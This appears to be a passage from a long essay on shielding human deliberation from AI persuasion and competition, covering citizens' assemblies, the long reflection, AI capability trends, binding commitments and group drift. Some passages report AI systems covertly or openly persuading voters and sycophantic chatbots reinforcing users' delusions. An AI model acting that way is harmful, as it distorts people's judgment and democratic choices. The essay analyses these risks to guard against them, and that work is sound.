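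Another response to the shortage of time and good faith is to have AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents, which are meant to save time because even AI-mediated discussions take up a lot of it. An agent of this kind is a modest version of a simulated deliberator. Millions of people could take part this way without leaving their jobs.

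In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, the political theorist Lowry Pressly asks what people may lose, as well as gain, when machines become their partners in democratic deliberation. Pressly is especially concerned with civic education and the experience of being a citizen, which have received less attention than AI's effects on policymaking.

One objection to treating AI agents as partners comes from reciprocity, which the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson put at the center of deliberative democracy. Citizens owe one another reasons because they must all live under the laws they make. A woman who argues for a tax will have to pay it, and her neighbors can hold her to what she said, whereas an AI agent doesn't pay the tax and nobody can hold it responsible in the same way. This is a good reason not to give AI agents votes or standing of their own, but the objection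 is weaker when an agent only passes on the views of a citizen who will pay the tax.

That agent also raises a concern about civic education. People learn to judge arguments, and to tolerate those who argue badly, by practicing with one another. If agents argue on their users' behalf for ten years, the users will have had little practice when someone asks them to approve the result. Enríquez and colleagues warn that citizens may become less able to reason on their own, which supports this concern, but no experiment has lasted long enough to measure the effect on a society.

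Participation may also become less equal. Jungherr (2025) argues that deliberation loses legitimacy if some groups stay away because AI makes them uncomfortable. Organizers could offer a human alternative, provided people who chose it had as much influence as those who sent an AI agent.

### Proposals that went to a public vote

Citizens' assemblies show how the public treats conclusions reached by a small group. In an assembly, ordinary people, mostly chosen at random, hear evidence over several weekends and vote on recommendations. In a few places, governments have then put those recommendations to a referendum.

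| Assembly and proposal | Members in favor | Voters in favor |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, new voting system | 95% | 58% in 2005, 39% in 2009 |
| Ontario, new voting system | 92% | 37% in 2007 |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage | 79% | 62% in 2015 |
| Ireland, lower minimum age for presidents | 50% | 27% in 2015 |
| Ireland, legal abortion | 64% | 66% in 2018 |

British Columbia required 60% approval in 2005, so its proposal failed despite winning a clear majority. Politicians made up a third of the Irish body that considered marriage and the presidency. In 2018, Irish voters allowed parliament to legislate on abortion by removing a constitutional ban, but they did not vote on the assembly's detailed scheme.

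The two Canadian assemblies backed their proposals almost unanimously, but both proposals failed in referendums. The members had spent months learning about voting systems, while many voters knew little about either the proposal or the assembly. In Ireland, the public had been arguing about marriage and abortion for years, so we can't simply credit the assemblies for the successful votes. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on an assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording.

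A sanctuary would probably face a wider gap, because its members would have spent ten years on the question, while the public might first encounter their reasoning a few months before the vote. Elster offers a partial solution in his Canal-U lecture, *The Optimal Design of a Constitution Making Process*. He recommends an hourglass-shaped process, with wide public debate before a small assembly meets, then more debate and a referendum after it reports. The public would then help frame the question and already be familiar with it when the assembly reported its answer.

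There is little general evidence that ratification helps. Elkins and colleagues found limited support for the view that public approval makes constitutions more legitimate and longer-lasting, and cautioned that many questions can't be answered with the available data. They also note that voters can usually only accept or reject a whole document. The prospect of a vote may matter more than the vote itself, because drafters who expect one have to think about what the public will accept.

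### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

Somebody must also stop people from taking irreversible steps while the process is running. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues that this would take an oppressive world government, because many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could undo except at enormous cost. Preventing such changes for centuries, he argues, would require far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, which involve a few exceptional dangers.

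Hanson adds that over centuries of enforced stability, people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision and the reflection might never end. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, similarly asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophy project would ever want to stop.

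Ord's version requires much less. In the passages Hanson quotes, Ord prefers only the binding international rules needed to keep a few countries from endangering everyone, and warns that a world government might itself lock in bad values. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the idea as an exact plan, and agrees that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years.

Other defenders would permit changes that are difficult to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. His objection is a problem for a general rule, but less of a problem for a short list of banned actions, because an action such as sending self-copying probes to other galaxies is much easier to identify than a gradual change in how people live.

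Some defenders reply that people are already fond of the status quo and that societies changed very slowly for most of human history. Both points make a long reflection look more feasible, but they also support Hanson's fear that people would never end it. Other defenders accept that the reflection would be somewhat dystopian but think the alternatives are worse, since uncontrolled competition might destroy humanity or most of what it values. Hanson, however, would rather have an unrestrained society of emulated human minds than an eternal reflection.

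Hanson's objection is strongest against a reflection that lasts for centuries and covers nearly everything. He allows that societies might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A ten-year sanctuary that needs a ban on a few kinds of space launch falls within that concession. A simulation that finishes in an afternoon needs almost no ban, but the public cannot follow the reasoning as it develops.

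### Refusing the result

Of the ways to protect deliberation, a sanctuary leaves outsiders most able to reject the results. Its members issue one statement, at a known time, and have no power to carry it out. Outsiders can read the members' reasons, question them when they come out, and vote no. None of this holds if the members also control the AI systems that would act on their conclusions.

A filter gives individuals more freedom at first, because they can switch it off. But it never produces a single result for them to reject, and after ten years they would judge it with opinions it had helped to form. In the forms Christiano proposed, simulation is the hardest to refuse, because an AI acts, without a vote, on its prediction of what people would eventually want. If the designers instead published the simulation's conclusions as advice, the public could refuse them as easily as a sanctuary's,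 provided the reasons were simple enough to follow.

All of this assumes that voters can think clearly. When the occupying powers wanted a referendum on West Germany's constitution, its framers doubted that a public vote would be safe. According to Elster, they argued successfully that it would give Communist propaganda a dangerous opening, and the state legislatures ratified the document instead. The framers may have been sincere, but anyone who expects to lose a vote can make the same argument.

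The basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough idea of the danger. Suppose 60% of voters support a sanctuary's proposal. The covert campaign in that experiment would have lowered support by about 1 point, and the proposal would still have won easily. If half the voters each had one openly persuasive conversation with a hostile AI just before voting, the 21-point effect would lower support by about 10.5 points, and the proposal would narrowly lose. A campaign on the other side might offset some of this loss, so the result could depend on which side had the better AI.

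Whether a yes vote is good evidence that a result is sound depends on how well voters can tell sound results from corrupted ones. Suppose manipulation has corrupted 5 of every 100 protected processes, and voters mistakenly reject 30% of the sound results.

| State of the voters | Corrupted results they reject | Corrupted share of the results they approve |
|---|---|---|
| They judge fairly well | 60% | 2.9% |
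| They can't tell the difference | 30% | 5.0% |
| The same manipulator has influenced them | 10% | 6.3% |

In the last case, approval makes a result slightly less trustworthy than it was before the vote. But voters still reject some corrupted results, so 4.5 take effect instead of 5. A vote by a manipulated public is therefore useful as a chance to reject results, even when approval is no evidence that a result is sound. Voters also reject 28 or 29 sound results, which is tolerable if they can ask for another attempt and very harmful if they can't.

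Organizers could make the vote harder to manipulate by holding it twice, about a year apart, and requiring a yes both times. Most of the AI's effect in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had faded by the time of the follow-up survey, so an attacker would have to win people over again. A second vote would do little against an AI companion that talks to its user every day. Requiring approval from several bodies, as the American and German constitutions did, would also help if those bodies relied on different AI systems and sources of news. Filters could protect the voters too, but somebody would have to authorize the filters, and the public could do that more safely before AI persuasion became strong.

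A no vote must also leave people with an acceptable alternative. If a rival state is already preparing to settle the nearest stars, voters who reject the sanctuary's plan will get the rival's plan instead of more time to think. They are then free to refuse only if some authority is strong enough to hold the rival back, and the public needs a way to remove that authority too.

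## When to begin and how to avoid an abrupt change

Voters can refuse a bad result only while better ones remain possible, so the timing of protection matters. If people begin late, someone may already have locked in their views or taken away their power to act on them. If they begin suddenly, their judgment may fail in conditions where nobody has tested it, as in the example of people who slowly go mad in slightly altered air. It is hard to avoid both dangers, because introducing a sanctuary or a filter carefully means testing it for years, and people may not have that long.

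### How fast AI is changing

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that rate held during a citizens' assembly lasting one year, time horizons would grow by a factor of

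2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Models could go from doing 27-hour tasks at the first session to doing 270-hour tasks, nearly seven working weeks, by the last. The members would still read and talk at the same speed.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% error would leave growth at between 8 and 13 times a year. The horizons themselves are less certain, and one kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Early in 2026, the forum essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

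Real work is messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Models also improve unevenly, in a way that is bad for deliberation. They have gained most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In a METR test, they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI may therefore help people build factories and weapons faster well before it can help them judge arguments about what is good. Persuasion probably improves quickly too, since an attacker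 can easily check whether it worked.

Progress may also speed up further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The plausible range is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to take over AI research sooner, but is much less sure that this would lead to runaway progress, because there might not be enough computing power for experiments.

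*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a thought experiment to show why speed matters even if nothing else goes wrong. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had taken only ten years, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within a day would have been quite different and much riskier. People who spent such a decade in a sanctuary would leave the world of 1925 and return to that of 2025.

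### Whether people will have ten years

A commenter on Christiano's 2021 essay asked how ten years or more of ordinary human discussion would fit with space settlement. Rivals would want to launch ships as soon as possible to claim the best places, and some ships would end up too far apart ever to communicate again. People would have to pause before the launches, finish deliberating before them, or find a way to get their conclusions to the ships. A ship could carry computer models of its owners and everyone they might want to consult. Or it could be built to obey only messages signed with a secret code, and people on Earth would send it instructions once they had decided.

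Christiano was optimistic about nearly all of this. He expected minds running on advanced computers to think perhaps a million times faster than people, so that a thousand years of thought would take about nine hours, while settling space would take decades or millennia. The commenter replied that this doesn't help people who think with biological brains. Christiano agreed, and said he didn't know whether anyone would wait long enough for their deliberation to matter. His best guess, though he thought something else was more likely to happen, was that fast agreements would come first and protect these people's share of the future, and that they could then take years or decades to decide what to do with it.

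He also guessed that each year's delay in settling space would reduce the future's value by about a billionth. A ten-year delay would then reduce it by one part in a hundred million, whereas he expected bad deliberation to reduce it by about a fifth. If these guesses are even roughly right, humanity as a whole should wait, but a state that waits while its rivals launch could lose nearly everything.

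A rival might grow very large before a sanctuary's ten years were over. A comment on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a space colony with a mass of a billion kilograms, which would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to take Mercury apart for materials. That is about 46.5 doublings, so a colony that doubled every month would finish in just under four years. A sanctuary that opened on the day the colony started would then be less than halfway through its ten years. The monthly doubling is an assumption, and the calculation ignores the need to get rid of heat, but the colony could grow at less than half that speed and still finish within the ten years.

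Christiano worried more about what might happen before anyone left the solar system, such as the invention of weapons that rivals could control only by acting together. Dai thought in the same discussion that some of the damage had already happened. He argued that cable news and social media had unintentionally worsened people's standards of reasoning, and that people who later isolated themselves might never recover what they had already lost.

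### Pausing and decoupling in practice

A pause in competition works only if nearly everyone joins. Suppose the world economy doubles every year and Alice, who owns a tenth of it, stops investing for three years to think. Her share falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 8) ≈ 1.4%

Under decoupling, her AI would go on investing for her and she would keep her tenth. But she would need an AI she could trust with everything she owns. Without one, she can protect her share only by getting her rivals to slow down too. People could therefore use both pausing and decoupling, starting with a partial pause and moving to decoupling as they gained good reason to trust their AI systems.

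The pause could begin with actions that are easy to see and hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement against sending missions beyond the solar system without very broad consent. Rules on claiming resources within the solar system could be written to take effect only once a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments that think the condition will never be met would expect to give up little by signing. Writing in 2025, almost sixty years after the last important agreement on outer space, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new ones by around 2027.

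They also discuss slowing AI itself. A country with a secure lead could give up some of it to proceed more cautiously, and governments could require companies to test models before release. Their least obvious suggestion is to speed up AI research early, so that less remains to be discovered during the most dangerous period and the fastest changes are less abrupt. This would give people more time with useful AI advice, but less time to prepare before they face strong persuaders.

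Decoupling would probably also need some limits on competition. Another commenter on Christiano's essay expected competition to keep producing situations that no user had considered, because rivals gain by surprising one another. If Bob's AI kept proposing new kinds of contract, Alice's AI would have to keep asking her what she wanted, and enough of these questions would draw her back into the competition.

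### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Alice and Bob have the best chance of a fair agreement while either of them might still win. Suppose Alice has an 80% chance of getting all the world's resources and Bob has a 20% chance. They could agree now that, whoever wins, she will get 80% of the resources and he will get 20%. To compare the deal with the gamble, assume that the value of resources to each of them grows with the square root of the amount, so a quarter of the world's resources is worth half as much as all of them.

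| | Value of the agreement | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Bob | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 | 0.20 |

Both should sign. But if they spend two years on the details and her chance of winning rises above 89% in the meantime, she will do better by refusing. Bob could offer to accept less, but he would get less the longer the talks lasted. Once she has won, she has no selfish reason to give him anything.

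MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to the United States and China, which could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. The reasoning also applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might now support rules to stop a small group from seizing the government, but those who later realize they could be in that group will have a reason to resist the rules.

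The argument depends on each side caring less about additional resources the more it already has. Someone who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with temples may value the last galaxy as much as the first, and would then be indifferent between getting a fifth of them and having a one-in-five chance of getting them all. A leader who is certain of winning, even wrongly, also has no reason to sign.

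Christiano suggested three remedies, which he called pretty weird. The simplest is a minimal agreement that Alice and Bob could make quickly, covering only how to decide their shares later. For example, they could agree to divide everything according to the best prediction of what they would have agreed to if neither had ever learned who won. This avoids rushing them into detailed terms that they might regret. But by the time the prediction is made, the winner may control every machine able to make it.

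They could also agree to avoid all news of the competition until they had worked out something better. This would take little extra effort in a sanctuary, where members already receive no news, and negotiators from rival states could enter one together while the outcome was still open. Outside a sanctuary, it would be hard to stay ignorant, because Bob would notice if his city lost its electricity. Each of them would also have to irreversibly forbid their own AI to tell them how the competition was going.

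The third remedy would come after the competition. If Alice has won, she could simulate a Bob who believes that he has won and see how generous he is to her. Bob would have done the same if he had won. So when Alice seems to have won, she can't be sure whether she is the real winner or part of Bob's simulation. If she is simulated and keeps everything, Bob will leave the real Alice with nothing. Measuring value as before, if she gives probability q to being the real winner, keeping everything is worth q to her, while offering half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, in either case. She should therefore share unless she is more than 71% sure that she is real.

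This works only if Alice has no proof that she is the real winner and simulations are good enough to fool the people in them. Bob also cannot make her run a simulation. Of the three remedies, governments could sign only the minimal agreement today, and they would still have to trust one another to keep it.

### Limits on binding commitments

Advanced AI might make such trust less necessary. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe treaties that two countries could build into their automated armies, so that the armies would not break them, and "treaty bots" that would enforce an agreement from outside. The same technology could hold people to promises they had come to regret. A believer could alter her own mind so that she could never doubt her faith, then do the same to her children.

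To prevent lock-in of this kind, Christiano favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. He thought free citizens could also lock in a bad idea, household by household or through a series of referendums, so he didn't see dictators as the main danger. He also suggested that the restrictions could end once people had shown a reasonably high level of competence.

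He called these restrictions paternalistic himself, and that is a serious objection. Adults already make commitments they may regret, including marriages, mortgages and monastic vows, and a promise is often valuable because it is hard to take back. A recovering gambler may have good reasons to ask an AI to block every casino for good. Whoever sets the test of competence would also decide whose convictions count as mature, and might well fail people whose religion seemed strange.

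Some restrictions are easier to defend than others. Many legal systems already refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells herself into slavery, partly because it would take away all her later choices. A ban on using AI to make a child's beliefs permanent protects someone who never agreed to the commitment. For adults, a law could let people bind themselves for a year at a time and require them to decide whether to renew without the AI's help. Someone with a 5% chance of changing her mind at each renewal would have about a 40% chance of getting out over ten renewals (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Renewals would do little for someone who could no longer question her beliefs.

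A blanket ban would also prevent the agreement that Alice and Bob need, which is worthless if the winner can cancel it. A law could therefore distinguish promises about how to treat other people from promises about what to believe. An agreement to leave a rival a fifth of the world's resources keeps more people able to choose later, while a promise never to hear an argument leaves fewer able to. Threats are a harder case, because a country that binds itself to retaliate against any attack with weapons of mass destruction could prevent a war or make one much worse.

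### Starting in reversible steps

Each method has parts that people could try now and parts that they could not use safely for some time, if ever.

| Method | Possible now | Needs AI that people have good reason to trust | Needs technology that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctuary | Stays of up to a year with human guards and old books | Looking after members' interests during a ten-year stay | Reliably detecting and reversing earlier manipulation |
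| Filter | Warnings, signatures, deposits and optional blocking | Checking messages written by AI systems as capable as the filter | Predicting where an honest moral discussion would lead |
| Simulation | Sealed forecasts of how volunteers will change their minds | Honest answers about what would happen to a person's possible successors | Simulating a particular person through years of thought |

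Organizers could learn a good deal from the first column if they ran trials of different lengths at the same time. Trial stays of one month, three months and a year would take sixteen months if run one after another, and AI time horizons would grow about 22-fold in that time at the present rate. If three groups entered on the same day, the trials would take a year, and the one-month group could report its problems in time to help plan later stays. Members of each group could give up chatbots first, then telephones, then visitors, with a few weeks between steps. If their judgment seemed to suffer, the organizers would have some idea which change was responsible and could reverse it.

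A filter could at first only add warnings, and only for a randomly chosen half of its volunteers, so that researchers could compare the two halves. Later, it could begin blocking messages while still letting people read the blocked ones. Simulations could first offer advice on questions whose answers people will learn within months, long before anyone acts on their conclusions about the distant future. At every stage, permission to continue should expire by a fixed date unless people renew it, so that a trial doesn't become permanent just because nobody ended it.

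Deciding when to move from small trials to full protection is harder, because nobody knows how long the present pace will last. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without one, each advance may seem too small to justify acting. But people can disagree about whether a trigger has been met. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is that AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. In early November 2026, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra, who had read only the public version of METR's assessment, thought the company had already crossed it.

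The public also can't check such a trigger properly. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. A trigger that depends on this kind of evidence may go off long after the public needed to act. Governments could instead set a date for fuller protection to begin, and postpone it only if developers showed publicly that progress had slowed. Protection might then start a few years too early, but that would be tolerable as long as people could still undo each step.

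## Detecting drift and ending the isolation

People can undo a mistake only if they notice it. Even a group that no manipulator can reach may drift into worse values or worse standards of reasoning, and this would probably feel like learning to its members. After Paul Christiano's 2021 essay on decoupling, he and Wei Dai argued about how serious this drift would be. Experiments with discussion groups and chatbots now provide some evidence.

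### Causes of drift

People hold some opinions partly because the right opinion, like the right clothes, can signal that they are loyal or clever. Robin Hanson has written about this comparison, and Dai concluded from it that opinions can change the way fashions do. Suppose the members of a sanctuary admire a woman who dislikes arguments that use numbers. Those who want her respect stop doing calculations in front of her, others copy them, and after three years nobody calculates anything. The group now reasons worse, although nobody has lied.

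Letting AI systems compete for wealth on people's behalf might not stop this. Dai noted that people now argue largely to raise their status, advance their careers and attract allies and partners, and asked what would happen to discussion once AI assistants took over the competition. People might become more honest, lose interest in arguing, or compete harder for one another's admiration because they had little else to compete for.

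New media can change how people reason without anyone intending it, as Dai believed cable news and social media had done. A sanctuary that admits no new technology avoids this problem, but people behind a filter are still exposed to it because the filter is itself a new medium. For example, they may stop reading long arguments if the filter summarizes every one.

Protection also removes a check on bad reasoning. Christiano worried about people whom competition now keeps from doing much damage, such as someone who never thinks about how to use her resources, or someone so careless that he will eventually build a misaligned AI or drive himself insane. Today such people would gradually lose ground to more careful people, but under complete decoupling they would keep their share.

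Dai suspected that a few groups may have hit on good standards of reasoning by luck, and that competition then spread them. Today's standards came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and to catch up in living standards. If so, hardly anyone may know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure, and nothing would bring a safe, wealthy society back to good standards once it began to drift.

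### The estimates of Dai and Christiano

Dai based the estimate that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value on what Dai saw at the time. In local policy debates, personal attacks had become normal, and people gave arguments more or less weight depending on the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to Dai were certain that the American presidential election had been stolen from Donald Trump, and Dai could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom Dai had trusted with a great deal of money, feared for Dai's life because Dai was about to get a COVID vaccine. These are one person's anecdotes from a few years. Dai agreed that they are not direct evidence of permanent decline, and such evidence would be hard to get without seeing the far future.

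Christiano's lower estimate was a loss of 10% to "easy" failures, which wise people could avoid, and 10% to "hard" ones. Competition might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones. He saw little evidence that societies get stuck in bad ideas for good. In many of the scenarios he could think of where reasoning got much worse, violence or insecure property played an essential part, and decoupling is meant to remove both. He also considered whether Communist China abandoned bad ideas only because it was failing to solve basic practical problems. That might support Dai, since a rich, protected society would not feel the same pressure, but Christiano didn't see much evidence for it.

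Dai replied by asking why Christiano was so sure that people would eventually "snap out of" their bad ideas, and what would make them do so. Over a long deliberation, the rate of recovery matters at least as much as the rate of error.

### Errors and repairs

Suppose a deliberation consists of many steps, each of which might be a month of discussion or one link in a delegation chain. If every step has a 1% chance of introducing an error that nobody ever corrects, the share of such deliberations still on track after 100 steps is

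0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Now suppose that a group that has gone wrong has a 10% chance of repairing the error at each step. In the long run, the share on track settles where new errors and repairs balance:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

| Chance of repair per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 1 in 23,000 |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Halving the error rate without repair would raise the 37% to about 61%, but nearly every group would still go wrong eventually. In a deliberation that lasts for generations, the ability to repair errors therefore matters more than extra care at each step.

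The estimates fit this picture if we treat the share of groups off track as the share of value lost. Christiano's estimate that a fifth of the value is lost then implies that repairs are four times as likely per step as errors. Dai's estimate that more than half is lost implies that errors are more likely than repairs.

The result changes if errors can become permanent. Suppose a group that is off track also has a 1% chance per step of locking in its error. Even with a 10% chance of repair per step, about 7% of groups would have locked in an error after 100 steps, and more than half after 1,000. Christiano's limits on binding commitments are meant to reduce this danger.

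The calculation assumes that the chance of repair stays constant. Drift could lower that chance, because a group that has lost the habit of checking arguments is less able to notice the loss.

### Discussion among like-minded people

In 2005, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people from Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, with separate groups for residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The earlier working paper (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) adds that members of each group also came to agree more with one another.

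Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the view they already share. They also want to fit in, so those with doubts keep quiet. A sanctuary deliberately separates people from outsiders, and Sunstein (2009) warns that separation makes this worse, because members can discredit whatever outsiders know or think, and nothing then interrupts the process.

Discussion rules can make a large difference, however. *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2013) describes a 2012 experiment in which people from the area around Turku, Finland, discussed immigration for a day. The researchers divided 207 people with clear views for or against immigration into groups of about eight, some like-minded and some mixed. Everyone heard a short briefing on basic facts. Each group had a trained moderator, who read out rules about giving reasons and respecting other opinions.

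On a 14-point scale, opponents of immigration became 1.8 points more favourable to it in the mixed groups and 0.67 points more favourable in the like-minded groups. The Colorado results would suggest that opponents in like-minded groups become less favourable. Supporters' views didn't change in the mixed groups and became slightly more favourable in the like-minded ones. The test was fairly gentle because the strongest opponents tended not to turn up.

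Since every group had a moderator and rules, this experiment couldn't show whether they made the difference. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reports an experiment that could, because it randomly assigned like-minded people to discuss a linguistic minority either freely or under deliberative rules. Free discussion made opinions more extreme, but discussion under the rules did not. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports another experiment, in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a refugee organization. Discussion consistently moved them towards fairer divisions.

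The largest body of evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin helped to develop. Randomly selected people receive balanced briefings, talk in moderated groups and question experts. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues analysed 21 of these polls, which gave them 2,601 pairings of a group with an issue. Groups moved towards the nearer extreme in only 45% of cases. On average, they shifted towards the middle by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Members' opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but usually not by much.

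Some changes were much larger. *America in One Room* brought together more than 500 American voters for a weekend of such discussions, and *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* compares them with a control group. Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 proposals and moved closer on 22 of them, according to Stanford News (2021). Colorado Politics (2026) reports that Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of these Republicans had thought undocumented immigrants paid no taxes, and learned during the discussions that they pay a good deal.

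A growing distance from the centre is a poor sign of drift, because moving towards an extreme isn't always a mistake. Luskin and colleagues point out that people who have hardly considered an issue often hold a view near the middle, and careful thought may lead them away from it. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) studied a Finnish experiment on immigration and found that participants who became more extreme did not differ from those who became more moderate in their social, cognitive or emotional profiles.

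These results are encouraging about a sanctuary's first weekend but provide little evidence about its tenth year. Twelve people chosen by lot start out as a mixed group, but living together may make them like-minded. A moderator who lives with them may come to share their assumptions and stop noticing when nobody challenges a claim.

### Feedback between people and language models

People who stay in society face another source of drift, because language models and people learn from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop. In its model, each person gathers evidence about an unknown quantity and consults an AI adviser, which forms its opinion from everybody's opinions. She treats the adviser as an independent source, although its opinion already includes hers. So she counts her own evidence twice, becomes more confident, and passes that confidence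 back to the adviser.

The harm depends on how much they trust one another. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives each person's stated opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the adviser's, where 1 means taking the opinion at face value. A group of n people will settle on an answer that differs from the truth if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Below that threshold, they find the truth as their evidence accumulates. Weights just above 0.1 are enough to make a hundred people fail, and weights of 0.29 are enough to make twelve people fail.

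The underlying theorem also applies to people who talk only to one another. If each of twelve members of a sanctuary listens to the other eleven without allowing for her own influence on their opinions, giving each of them a weight above one-eleventh leads the group astray. The model leaves out people's ability to ask where an opinion came from, so keeping track of sources is a practical defence.

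Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop, with a language model playing both the adviser and 100 people who consulted it. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one extreme. They then measured how varied users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were in 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards each time a new version of the model came into use. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, because something else may have changed at the same time as the updates.

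In a long exchange with one person, a chatbot's own earlier messages may make an error persist. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 19 people's chat logs as the earlier study by Moore and colleagues, and traced how delusions passed between user and chatbot. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on what the chatbot wrote next. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and was the larger of the two after about two turns. The largest accumulated effect was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. The analysis shows which messages tended to follow which, but does not prove cause. Still, it would be a simple precaution for an adviser to start each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

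Chatbots may also make people less willing to hear corrections from one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one study that lasted three weeks. Discussing personal problems with a flattering AI made participants feel good at the time but didn't make them more intellectually humble or closer to the people around them. Noticing the flattery may not help. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral into delusion.

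Some losses are invisible to the people who suffer them. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research in which writers who took ideas from a language model produced stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more similar to one another. Each writer could see that her own work had improved, but only someone who read all the stories could see that they had become less varied.

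### Checks on a drifting group

Organizers can get this wider view by comparing separate groups, which helps against both drift and manipulation that members bring in. If drift works like fashion, different groups should drift in different directions. Suppose four groups each have a 9% long-run chance of being off track, as in the earlier example. If the groups are independent, there is about a 32% chance that at least one is off track, but only about a 1 in 15,000 chance that all four are.

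The comparison fails if all the groups share a source of error. In the Finnish immigration experiment, everyone heard the same briefing, and every statistically detectable change was towards a more favourable view. The briefing may have corrected mistakes or been slanted, and comparing the groups can't show which. Separate groups should therefore have different libraries and moderators, and some should have no AI adviser.

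A fixed record of the members' starting views would show how far they had moved. Members are supposed to change their minds, so the record should also cover their standards of reasoning. Each member could grade fifty old arguments on subjects unrelated to the group's task when they join, then grade some of the originals mixed with a fresh selection of similar arguments every year. If members begin to accept arguments they once rejected, and can't explain what they have learned, their standards have probably drifted. Members could also answer important questions twice, once anonymously and once in front of the group. A growing gap between the answers would suggest that people were professing beliefs out of loyalty.

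A falling variety of views can serve as an early warning, as Qiu and colleagues propose for language models. But people who discover the truth also come to agree, so the response to falling variety should be to examine their reasons rather than automatically try to restore disagreement.

Safe competition could restore some of the pressure that isolation removes. Groups might compete to predict the results of experiments, with the results sealed before the groups entered isolation, or to design a better water supply for their own settlement. A group with bad habits of reasoning will often get facts wrong, so its failures could expose habits that also affect its moral conclusions. Christiano thought a careful group should look for choices that would cause it to lose to rivals in the outside world and ask whether it still endorsed them. Sometimes it should, since treating people kindly may put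 a group at a competitive disadvantage.

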